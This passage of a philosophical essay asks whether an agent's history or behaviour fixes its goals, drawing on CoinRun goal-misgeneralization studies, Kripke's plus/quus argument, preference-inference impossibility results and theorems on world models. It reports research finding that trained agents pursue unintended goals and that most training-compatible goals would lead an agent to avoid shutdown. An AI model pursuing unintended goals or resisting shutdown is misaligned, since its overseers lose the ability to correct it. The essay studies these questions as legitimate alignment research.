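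Even as a proposal, it needs the judgements and a preference for short programs, and no list of inputs and outputs contains either. Pyinya takes the judgements from evolution, arguing that an organism wouldn't exist unless its ancestors had acted rightly for their surroundings, so the proposal also relies on the causal past. A commenter on the first post complained that an ACI agent only looks back and depends on a caretaker to decide what to teach it. Pyinya answered that natural or artificial selection plays that part. Another commenter, responding to an earlier version of the derivation that has since been replaced and retitled *(A Failed Approach) From Precedent to Utility Function*, pointed out that extinctions have precedent too. Pyinya replied that no ancestor of a living organism died before reproducing. That is true, but it was also true of the dodos alive when the first Dutch sailors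 arrived, and dodos still went extinct.

A later post, *ACI#6*, tries to do without a separate judgement. An agent looks through its memories and finds that its own body has never been hotter than 1,000 kelvin, although other objects have. It concludes that a special rule applies to its body, and such rules are what people call goals. The rule holds because an agent that had become that hot would have no memories to look through. Pyinya compares this to the statistician Abraham Wald's advice in the Second World War to armour bombers where the returning planes had *no* bullet holes, because planes hit there had not come back.

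Most people also have no memory of visiting Peru, but few of them have the goal of staying out of Peru. Pyinya could answer that survival depends on avoiding great heat, not on avoiding Peru. But an agent has no memory of overheating and dying, so it can't tell from its own memories which absences mattered. Wald could tell because he knew that other planes had taken off.

*Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2014) describes a simulated robot whose record of its past is part of the mechanism that produces its behaviour. The robot stores this record as a collection of nodes. Each node contains a past state of the robot's sensors and motors, how that state was changing at the time, and a weight that affects the node's influence. When the robot comes close to a stored state, it tends to move as it moved before. Each repetition strengthens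 the pattern and makes it more likely to recur.

A habit of this kind can fade if the robot stops repeating it. In *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022), the same two researchers argue that such robots therefore have problems of their own, instead of ones a designer sets for them. Different habits formed spontaneously in their simulations, and habits were more alike between robots with the same kind of sense than between robots with different kinds. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* builds on this view of habit in a controller meant to produce goal-oriented behaviour.

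This may be the most natural route from a record to something like a goal, since whatever keeps the habit going counts as success and the robot needs no observer or judge. But an agent doesn't always want to keep a habit going. A smoker who is trying to quit has a self-sustaining habit and a goal that opposes it. The habit also depends on both the controller and the record, because a robot that stored the same past but never consulted it would form no habits.

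### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game with computer-generated levels. The player starts at the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and wins by touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that actions that lead to reward become more likely. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. In the training levels, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. An agent trying to get the coin would therefore have made the same moves and earned the same reward as one trying to reach the end.

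The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that an agent keeps its abilities outside its training conditions but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend.

Such an agent still collects many coins, because they are often in its way. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports a replication in which a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

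"Reach the end" is itself ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the end wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by making the wall passable.

| Possible goal | Coin at the end | Coin moved | Passable end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | runs to the end | goes to the coin | goes to the coin |
| Reach the wall | runs to the end | runs to the end | stops at the wall |
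| Keep moving right | runs to the end | runs to the end | goes through the wall |
| *What the agent did* | ran to the end | usually ran to the end | went through, 114 times out of 114 |

The agent was trained using an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just short of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to them. The actor and critic were trained on the same play but ended up favouring different things, and neither favoured the coin.

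The researchers test whether a program like this has goals by comparing how well two kinds of hypothesis predict its behaviour: that it is pursuing some reward, or that it is following a fixed policy with no aim. In a small grid world, the test assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a program that reliably went to where its target used to be, and 0.0674 to one that got stuck when it started from a new place. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger environments.

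The same approach shows what happens when two goals fit the record equally well. By Bayes' rule,

P(coin | record) / P(end | record) = [P(record | coin) / P(record | end)] × [P(coin) / P(end)]

If both goals lead to the same moves, the first ratio on the right is 1, so the odds between the goals are the same after a million levels as they were before the first level.

CoinRun makes it easy to describe two agents with the same record and different goals, though it doesn't itself provide such a pair. Suppose someone writes a program to seek coins, and it happens to have received the same inputs as the trained agent and made the same moves, including the clumsy early ones. Both are now about to play a level with the coin in the middle. The program will stop for the coin, and the trained agent will run past it. If they have goals at all, their goals already differ while their records are still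 the same, so recorded history doesn't fix goals.

Even before the coin moves, the two agents differ in what they would do if it were elsewhere. This is a problem for a defender who might say that, until then, both have the same vague goal of getting to the coin at the end. But the difference is part of their behaviour profiles, so the pair, like the two thermostats, does not count against the claim about profiles.

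### How learners choose between goals

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) call the goals that an agent's record leaves open its *training-compatible goal set*. The set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions during training were the best available. For CoinRun, this includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end. The set is usually very large, because the rewards of states the agent never visited can be rearranged without contradicting its past. Ten unvisited states with different rewards allow 10!, or 3,628,800, arrangements. Under several simplifying assumptions, Krakovna and Kramar prove that most goals in the set would lead an agent to avoid being shut down in a new situation, even though it never faced that choice in training.

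A slightly more varied record can greatly change the agent's behavior. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level and found that the agent could then handle coins anywhere.

But a record that rules out the wrong goal doesn't guarantee that the agent will acquire the right one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove this for ordinary reward training. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible. If the two goals require different behavior in at most 2% of levels, an agent that pursues the wrong one scores at most 0.02 below the best possible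 average, so training may stop without correcting it. The researchers also prove that, in the ideal case, a different method avoids the problem by finding the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and training it on those. In their experiments, current versions of this method did better than ordinary training but sometimes still produced the wrong goal.

How an agent learns also matters. In the 2023 replication, another agent kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, though it received no rewards there. This agent turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. It had extra inputs to learn from, but none of them indicated which goal was right.

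The largest study so far, Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Most of these then learned to find a second object. Afterwards, each agent was offered 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. Each agent's choices were consistent enough that object scores based on some of them predicted its more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents kept some of their preference for the first object's features after training on the second. Where the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably.

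These agents tended to follow shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one of their own agents. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. The agents had different records, so they are not a matched pair, but in both studies colour and shape had appeared together in training, and some other factor determined which one the agents followed.

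Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training. This is probably the best evidence that history determines goals, and it seems strong for one kind of learner. But the model includes settings for how similar that kind of learner finds different features. A learner that saw colours and shapes differently would need different settings, and the same training could give it different goals.

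### Plus and quus

Further tests can distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from that of reaching the wall, and the goal of reaching the wall from that of moving right. Kripke's argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* implies that no number of tests would leave only one candidate goal. His example is about what a person means by a word, but it also applies to goals, since someone who means addition by "plus" aims to give the sum when asked what 68 plus 57 is.

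Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. You work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic says that you should have answered 5, because what you always meant by "plus" was *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both addition and quaddition. The sceptic agrees that 68 + 57 is 125, but asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant addition and not quaddition. His question is about what you already meant, so it differs from the familiar worry that the future may not be like the past.

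The obvious answer, that you learned a general method such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together, doesn't settle what you meant, because you have also applied the word "count" only a finite number of times. Perhaps you meant *quount*, which is to count normally unless one of the heaps has 57 or more things in it, in which case you say 5. Any rule you cite to explain that method can be reinterpreted in the same way.

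Doing the sum and answering 125 rules out that version of quus, but not one that departs from addition at 1,000. However long the record gets, infinitely many functions agree with it. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) consider a possible way out, in which a learner assumes that a general claim is true until it meets a counterexample, and then changes its mind once. They reply that this presupposes that the words in the claim keep the same meaning as the examples accumulate, which the sceptic questions.

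### What you would have said

The most popular reply is that you meant addition because you *would* have answered 125 if anyone had asked. This reply only extends the recorded history to the behaviour profile. It easily handles quus as Kripke first defines it, and it also distinguishes the two CoinRun agents.

One of Kripke's two main objections is that people's dispositions to add are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you heard the end of them. Your behaviour profile covers these questions, but it contains silence or confusion for them instead of a sum. It therefore fits a function that matches addition for all the numbers you can manage and differs beyond them. Saying that you would give the right answer with a bigger brain and a longer life doesn't solve this, because nobody knows what people would do with such brains. We would have to assume that they would carry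 out their intention to add, and the reply was supposed to explain that intention.

Simon Blackburn responded in 1984 that ordinary dispositions also cover situations the object could never be in. A fragile glass would break if struck near a distant star, even if it could never survive the journey there. That seems a fair answer to Kripke's objection about finiteness, but it doesn't answer his other objection.

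The objection to equating what people mean with their dispositions is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit is bad at addition. But if what people mean is whatever matches their dispositions, that person correctly computes a slightly different function, and nobody could ever make a systematic mistake. A person's dispositions include both right and wrong answers, without marking which are which. A defender could count only the answers people give when things go normally, but then needs an account of "normally" that doesn't amount to "when they get the sum right". Some philosophers define it by what evolution selected a capacity to do, which makes meaning depend on the causal past as well as on dispositions.

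Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means. If that were so, no two people with the same profile would mean different things, and the claim that history fixes meaning would be trivially true. Kripke's objections instead challenge the view that people really do mean addition and that their profile makes this so. Proofs that an agent's complete behaviour can fit opposite goals challenge the same view in a different way.

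### Simplicity and inner states

Another reply is that addition is simpler than quaddition. Kripke answers that simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses once it is clear what would make each true, but the sceptic is asking what would make it true that you meant one rather than the other. People can also mean something complicated. For example, a shopkeeper might well use a rule that gives ordinary totals up to a limit and a fixed price beyond it.

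One could argue, as David Lewis did in 1983, that simplicity helps determine what a person means, as well as being evidence for it. On his view, some properties and functions are objectively more natural than others, and part of what makes it true that a person means addition is that addition is the more natural candidate. If this standard is the same for everyone, and an agent's goal is by definition the simplest one that fits its recorded history, then recorded history does fix goals. But under this definition, the two imagined CoinRun agents would wrongly count as having the same goal until one stopped for the coin. Lewis's idea works better when applied to the whole behaviour profile, where naturalness can help determine which function a person means when their dispositions fit more than one.

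If simplicity instead means what a particular agent finds easy to learn, it does not favour the expected answer, that the agent seeks the coin. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the CoinRun agent learned to move right because that was easier than learning to seek the coin. This kind of simplicity depends on the learner's design or evolution, so appealing to it uses information beyond the history of inputs and outputs.

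A third reply appeals to something in the mind at the time, such as a feeling, a picture or an instruction. This adds to both the recorded history and the profile, since two people could behave alike and differ inwardly. Kripke lets his opponent cite anything that ever went through your mind, but he argues that none of it settles what you meant. A distinctive feeling, like a headache, doesn't determine what answer you should give for 68 and 57, and a picture or an instruction can be applied in more than one way. If someone says that meaning addition is a special state unlike any other, he finds it mysterious how a finite mind could contain a state that settles infinitely many answers.

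Kripke argues that tracing how a physical machine carries digits doesn't settle which function it computes, because real machines are also finite and sometimes break down, and only the designer's intentions determine which outputs are faults. The CoinRun agent is a modest example of this difficulty. When researchers examined its critic, they found a second candidate for the agent's goal and had no obvious reason to treat it as the real one.

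### Correction by other people

Kripke gives an answer that he presents as Wittgenstein's. He accepts that no fact about a person considered alone makes it true that they mean addition, but he says people have conditions for *saying* that someone does. A teacher says that a child has learned to add when the child's answers agree with the teacher's often enough, and withdraws the remark if the child starts to answer 5. Kripke's account adds how other people respond, which is in neither the record nor the profile.

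Suppose two pupils have had the same lessons so far, and neither would carry in certain sums. One lives among people who add as we do. The other lives on an island where everyone has always calculated the way these two pupils would. The pupils have the same recorded history and the same behaviour profile, but only the first makes mistakes. If they mean different things by "plus", neither the record nor the profile fixes meaning. The causal past might still fix it, since their lessons came from different communities. Kripke would probably not call this a difference in the pupils' minds, because his conditions concern what others are entitled to say about them.

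Defining the correct answer as whatever the community would say would not help, because communities have also given only finitely many answers, and they make mistakes. Kripke notes this and rejects the definition.

### Language models and long sums

Barman and colleagues apply the argument to language models, which learn from a finite collection of text. They reason that a model that had learned addition should be able to add longer numbers too, perhaps with a gradual loss of accuracy. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on sums with numbers of up to 15 digits. It answered 94.44% of new sums of that size correctly, but only 0.10% with numbers of 16 or 17 digits, and none with 18 or 19.

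After the model's ordinary training, a simple classifier could usually identify the last digit of each number being added from the model's internal state, but could identify the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time. Extra training raised that to 84.8%, but the model still failed on longer sums. Another model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved more when the researchers gave it information about which digits line up. Its accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer than any in its training rose from zero to 34.20%.

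Larger models also received an explicit digit-by-digit rule and were asked to show each step. Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 five-digit sums right, but it followed the rule correctly in only 24 of those. On 35-digit sums, it got 39 right.

These were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Kripke's point about mistakes also makes them hard to interpret. A model that fails at 16 digits may have learned a function that stops there, or it may have learned addition but carry it out badly. Most people would also fail to add two 35-digit numbers in their heads. The sudden collapse is some evidence that the small models had not learned a general procedure. But even a model with perfect scores at every length tested would fit endless variants of quus, as Barman and colleagues accept.

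They think Kripke's own answer reveals an important difference between people and models. A speaker belongs to a community that keeps correcting them, whereas a model under test faces a fixed list of questions. This contrast holds for a test but is weaker for a model in use, because developers retrain it and users correct it. If we can say that a child means addition because others correct the child, it is hard to see why we couldn't say the same of a model.

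## A chooser whose complete behaviour fits opposite goals

The two CoinRun agents had the same record, but an observer who knew their behaviour profiles could have told them apart. So suppose an observer knows an agent's whole profile. Kripke argued that even this leaves open what a person means, partly because people are disposed to make mistakes. A result from computer science makes that point more precise and applies it to goals. Other results show that competent behaviour settles a lot about what an agent must know about its surroundings, and some philosophers think it also leaves little doubt about the agent's goals, provided we interpret the agent sensibly.

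### Three accounts of a tea drinker

Whenever Ana can have either tea or coffee, she takes tea. She would do so at any hour, in any company and after any number of earlier cups. Her choices fit the obvious explanation, that she likes tea and picks what she likes. They also fit someone who dislikes tea and always picks what she likes least, or a device with no preferences that always outputs "tea".

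Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe such cases by splitting an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. The *planner*, p, is a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's rationality, bias and incompetence. A planner and a reward function fit an agent with policy π if p(R) = π. At least three such pairs fit Ana:

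| Planner | Score for tea | Score for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the drink with the highest score | 1 | 0 | tea |
| Take the drink with the lowest score | −1 | 0 | tea |
| Take tea, whatever the scores | 0 | 0 | tea |

Asking Ana which drink she prefers doesn't help, because her answer is another output. If she says "tea", she may be a maximiser who values honesty and is telling the truth, or a minimiser who hates lying and therefore lies. Whatever she says or does, reversing both the planner and the reward function gives a second description that fits equally well.

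Every reward function fits every policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this with a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the given policy. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer goals from behaviour, usually avoid the problem by assuming that people choose well apart from random slips. But many human errors are systematic, and under that assumption a repeated mistake looks like a preference.

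Suppose a friend wants to help Ana by ordering her drink, but knows only that her reward function fits her behaviour. If her scores could be 1 for tea and −1 for coffee, or the reverse, the wrong drink gives her 2 points less than the right one. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1 point. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that, without further assumptions, no strategy can guarantee a loss of less than half the worst possible one.

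### Why simplicity does not help

One might expect the simplest description to be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity, K, of a planner and reward function by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces them. Anyone who has a pair that fits can work out the policy by running the planner on the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a short program can also turn the policy into a strange pair that fits it. One such pair is the planner that always returns the policy, with a reward of zero for everything. Another is a maximiser that scores 1 for doing exactly what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. It follows that

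K(strange pair) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c

where c is the length of the short program that makes the conversion.

The maximiser in that second pair never makes a mistake, because its only goal is to do what it does. A realistic account of a person has to identify which actions are mistakes, and that takes much more information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the size of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that a realistic pair is more complex than the strange ones, so preferring simplicity would favour the wrong answer. They haven't proved this, but it seems likely.

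Simplicity also fails to distinguish a realistic reward function from its opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward function adds little more than two minus signs. Even a few bits can matter: if each extra bit halves a description's probability, a ten-bit difference gives odds of 1,024 to 1. But which description is shorter depends on whether the programming language has a built-in command for finding the largest number, which favours the maximiser, or the smallest, which favours the minimiser.

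These results concern what an observer can infer. They refute the claim that the behaviour profile *fixes* goals only if different descriptions could be true of different agents with the same profile. That seems possible for the tea lover and the device, since they could differ in their internal processing. It is less clear for the maximiser and the minimiser. If a low score makes Ana pursue something in everything she does and says, perhaps giving it a low score is what we call liking it. The two descriptions would then differ only in notation, like two account books that record the same debts, one as positive numbers and the other as negative. Someone who thinks liking is a feeling would disagree, because two people could behave identically even if tea tasted unpleasant to only one of them.

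### What rationality leaves open

Now assume that Ana is rational, in the sense that she takes an option more often the better it is for her, and that she knows what her actions lead to. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a result that the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar published in 2002. Given these assumptions, her behaviour determines her reward function except for a term that depends on the situations she passes through:

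r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Here *s* is the present situation, *a* is her action, *s′* is the next situation, β is the weight she gives to the next moment compared with this one, and E is an average over what might happen. Φ can be any function of the situation.

Suppose Φ is 5 in a café and 0 elsewhere, and β is slightly below 1. The new reward function r′ adds almost 5 points when Ana enters the café, subtracts 5 when she leaves, and subtracts a small amount for each moment she stays. These changes cancel out, so r and r′ lead to the same choices.

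This is much milder than the difference between liking and disliking tea, and changing Ana's surroundings can reduce it further. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that two reward functions that lead to the same choices in one setting can lead to different choices when the same actions have different consequences.

But the result assumes that Ana's beliefs about her actions are correct. If an observer has to work out her beliefs as well as her goals, her behaviour again fits opposite goals.

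### Goals and beliefs that vary together

McGregor and colleagues attribute goals and beliefs together. They start from a system's policy and imagine connecting the system to an environment that receives its outputs and returns sensor readings. The environment also produces a success signal, which the system can't see. The environment represents the surroundings the system believes it is in, which may be quite unlike the real ones, and the signal represents what the system wants. An attribution is *permissible* if no other policy would be more likely to succeed at least once in that environment.

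Suppose Ana uses a machine with buttons marked T and C, and always presses T. We can interpret this as a case where T gives tea and her goal is to get tea, or one where T gives coffee and her goal is to get coffee. She is perfectly rational under both interpretations, so assuming she is rational doesn't settle which drink she wants. The drink's taste doesn't settle it either, because taste reaches her as a sensor reading, and both imagined environments can return the same readings.

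Every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is certain whatever the system does, every policy is equally good. A stricter requirement is that the attribution *specify* the behaviour, so that the system's policy is the only one that does best. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic system has an attribution that meets this requirement, and that no other system does.

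Ana's case shows how the proof works. Suppose each press of T has a one-in-two chance of success, but the first press of C makes success impossible from then on. Ana always presses T, so she eventually succeeds with probability 1. Someone who presses C on the fourth turn has only three chances, so the probability falls to 7/8. Any departure from Ana's policy lowers the probability of success, so her policy is the only best one. A person who tosses a coin to choose between T and C is mixing several fixed policies. If the mixture is the best possible, each of those policies must be equally good, so the mixture is not the *only* best policy.

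This theorem doesn't imply that a deterministic system's behaviour reveals its goal. The theorem goes from descriptions to behaviour, and many very different descriptions can specify the same behaviour. For example, suitable versions of the tea and coffee attributions both specify Ana's behaviour.

Attributions can also diverge over time. Suppose a system's first move succeeds with probability 0.9, but the system can't sense whether it did. If the move succeeded, the system would need action A to succeed again. If it failed, the system needs action B to succeed. It only has to succeed once, so it should choose B. An observer who starts watching at this point could say that the system thinks it has probably succeeded and doesn't care about succeeding again, or that it wants to succeed and is sure its first move failed.

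The framework does not rank these attributions. For a deterministic system, one of them is always that the system believes it will lose all hope of success unless it does exactly what it does. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's strange maximiser. McGregor and colleagues doubt that this explanation would often be useful, and suspect that limits on a system's memory or other resources will help identify better ones. The framework also can't distinguish believing that a jar contains seven biscuits from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49.

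McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from other systems, even in principle. Tests meant to do this start with a class of agents and a class of non-agents, but the theorem suggests that any deterministic system could belong to either.

### What competent behaviour shows about the world

An observer who knows an agent's goal can infer much more from its behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes research on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game they are serving in. Assuming they do, and with some restrictions on the form of their beliefs, an observer can infer from where they serve how they think each direction affects their chance of winning.

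Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a general result of this kind. Their agents take goals as instructions, and an observer can learn about an agent's surroundings by giving it carefully chosen ones. Suppose a robot uses a drinks machine whose T button gives tea 70% of the time. The observer tells it to do either of two things:

- raise its left arm, then press T ten times and get tea at most *k* times;
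- raise its right arm, then press T ten times and get tea more than *k* times.

A competent robot will choose whichever is more likely to succeed. It will raise its right arm when *k* is 6 or less and its left arm when *k* is 7 or more. The observer sees the change at 7 and estimates the probability of tea as 7/10, without looking at the machine or inside the robot.

For the theorem, the environment must have a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent must have at least two possible actions, see the state fully and follow a deterministic policy. It must also be competent: for every goal with up to *n* steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

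|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps and 0.02 for goals of up to 1,001. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it meets the condition for long enough goals. But the error can be large compared with the probability of a rare event, so the agent may know little about rare events. If an agent is competent only at goals that its next action will settle, its policy may contain no information about these probabilities.

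The researchers tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions, but the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The agent's ability to pursue many goals is important. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the best policy for a single reward contains *n* log *m* bits of information about an environment with *n* states and *m* actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, far too few to record perhaps as many as 1,900 separate probabilities.

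Levine (2026) uses a thermostat in *Math for AI Safety* to show why competence has to extend across different conditions. If someone connects the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will keep sending the "heat" signal and make a cold room colder. To keep succeeding after changes like this, an agent would need some way to track what its outputs do.

Several later results weaken the theorem's assumptions or identify its limits. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. This method needs that condition because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options would always have at least half the best possible chance, and its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that, for deterministic agents, goals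 with only two alternatives are enough and make the error shrink faster, in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*.

Cifuentes's theorem covers even agents that can't see what state they are in, and so might achieve a goal without ever finding out. It applies to them because the observer's instructions refer to the real states. If the instructions referred only to what the agent can observe, and every state looked the same, a perfectly competent agent would not need to know the transition probabilities, and no one could recover them from its policy. So the wording of the goals is part of what connects the recovered model to the real world.

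Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that real agents are competent at everything. They prove that an imperfect agent that responds only to its present state can't stay within any fixed failure rate as goals become longer. They instead check individual transitions, which requires a reliable outside estimate of each transition's probability. For goals of 100 steps, this reduced the guaranteed error from 5.31% to 0.67%. In a 625-cell maze, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at transitions that had passed the check. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the agent often went round in circles.

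They also prove that when an agent is incompetent, one can construct a false model of the world in which its behaviour would be competent. An observer therefore can't tell from the policy alone whether the agent is incompetent or is acting competently on a false model, just as Ana's behaviour could mean that she wants tea or that she is wrong about the buttons.

By "contain", Richens and colleagues mean that the policy determines a model. The agent might not use that model to plan, and they make no claim about what it knows in a deeper sense. Their result doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because the observer supplies the goals and assumes that the agent is good at pursuing them. Levine points out that no one can recover an agent's goal and its model together from behaviour without further assumptions.

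### Predicting an agent in a new setting

An agent's behaviour in one setting may not determine what it would do in another, even if its goal is known. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI system chooses whatever it expects to have the best results, that observers can see how good the results are, and that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its original setting.

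In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B, and each patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. The AI could have either of two internal models. Both agree with everything observed so far, but they differ about patients who take a second drug that changes their blood pressure:

| Internal model | Chance of a good result with A | Chance of a good result with B | AI's choice |
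|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second | 80% | 40% | A |

The existing data limit what the AI could believe. B's advantage over A, measured as a difference in probability, must lie between −0.4 and 0.8, whereas without the data it could be anywhere from −1 to 1. In other cases the limits are narrow enough to rule out a decision. But if the AI learns only that something relevant has changed, and not how, the data don't rule anything out.

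Uncertainty about the goal widens the range. If the AI is pursuing its own idea of health, which counts at least 90% of the good results as good, B's advantage could be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. If observers know nothing about how the AI's idea of health relates to theirs, the range goes back to −1 to 1.

AIs with these two models would have different behaviour profiles, because they would respond differently to news of the second drug. Beliefs about fairness are a harder case for the view that the profile fixes the mind. Bellot and colleagues count a decision as fair if the same patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. If 70% of patients in one group do well, the AI's behaviour in its original setting is compatible with believing that membership of the other group would have changed that figure by anything from a 70-point fall to a 30-point rise. An AI that cares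 only about actual results might never act on such a belief. One could ask the AI what it believes, but relying on its answer would require another assumption about its goals.

### The interpretivists' reply

Interpretivists can accept all these proofs and still deny that every description that fits is a serious candidate. The philosopher Donald Davidson made this case through *radical interpretation*, the task of working out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts his version with David Lewis's, which lets the interpreter use all the physical facts about the stranger, including what happens in the brain. Davidson allows only behaviour, so if his interpreter could succeed, that would support the claim that behaviour is enough.

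Davidson's interpreter follows a *principle of charity*, treating a stranger's beliefs as mostly true and consistent, and their actions as mostly reasonable given those beliefs. In his view, a creature we could not interpret this way would have no beliefs at all. Charity rules out the interpretations in which Ana always does what she likes least or is wrong about which button gives tea. Davidson compared choosing among the remaining interpretations to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius for measuring temperature. That comparison fits some of the mathematical results well. For example, doubling all of Ana's scores doesn't change what she prefers.

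Dennett has an answer to the third account of Ana, the device with no preferences. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains his view, a system has beliefs and desires only if interpreting it as having them explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A machine stuck on "tea" fails this test. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out this part of Dennett's view.

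Dennett also argues that rival interpretations of a whole person would be very hard to find. He once composed a small crossword with two complete solutions, which took some ingenuity, and a person's life constrains an interpretation far more than a few clues constrain a crossword's solution. If two interpretations did fit equally well, he would say that no deeper fact makes one of them correct.

The crossword analogy explains why two *sensible* interpretations are unlikely to both fit, but it does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Their reversed description exists for every policy, however complicated, so observing more behaviour can never rule it out. The interpreter rejects it on grounds of charity, not because of the amount of behaviour it has to fit.

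Charity doesn't always favour one interpretation either. Imagine a man who bets on horses every Saturday and usually loses. He may enjoy betting and understand the odds, or he may want money and overestimate his chances. The first interpretation gives him truer beliefs, and the second gives him a more ordinary desire. His behaviour profile helps decide between them, because it includes what he would do if someone showed him his losses. If he would stop, he was probably mistaken, and if he would carry on happily, he probably enjoys it. But he might also carry on miserably, and then people could reasonably disagree about whether he wants to bet or can't help it. This indeterminacy matters more than a choice of temperature scale, because a good friend would help him get to the racecourse if he wants to bet and keep him away if he can't help it.

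In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), J. Robert G. Williams argues that a correct interpretation of a person must be more than consistent. Consistency alone would allow us to say that she has no opinions about anything outside a small bubble around her, as long as her opinions about the inside explained her movements. Williams thinks the correct interpretation makes her as reasonable as possible, so that she believes what her evidence supports and acts on good reasons. This rules out the bubble, since her evidence supports many beliefs about things outside it. But the interpretation starts from more than inputs and outputs, because what the person's perceptions and intentions are about is already settled. Williams explains that by their biological functions, so his account relies partly on the causal past.

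### Where the norms come from

Norms of charity and rationality are not in an agent's record or behaviour profile. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions of this kind, because they often agree about what others want, and that they can't have learned them from observation alone. If so, the norms come at least partly from how interpreters' minds develop, not from the history of the agent they are interpreting.

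This does not by itself refute the claim that the profile fixes goals. If one correct set of norms applies to everyone, with only behaviour as evidence, two agents with the same profile will always get the same interpretation. Lewis's appeal to natural properties has the same result.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same actions. If neither group is wrong, behaviour fixes an agent's goals only relative to an interpreter.

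Norms of rationality can also depend on facts about what is inside the agent. It seems unfair to call someone irrational for forgetting something she could not have remembered, so a reasonable norm would allow for the limits of her memory. But two systems could behave identically when one has a poor memory and the other has a good memory it doesn't use. Under that norm, we might excuse the first but count the second's behaviour as evidence of what it wants. Dennett's test has a similar consequence, because the mechanism affects how well a physical explanation works.

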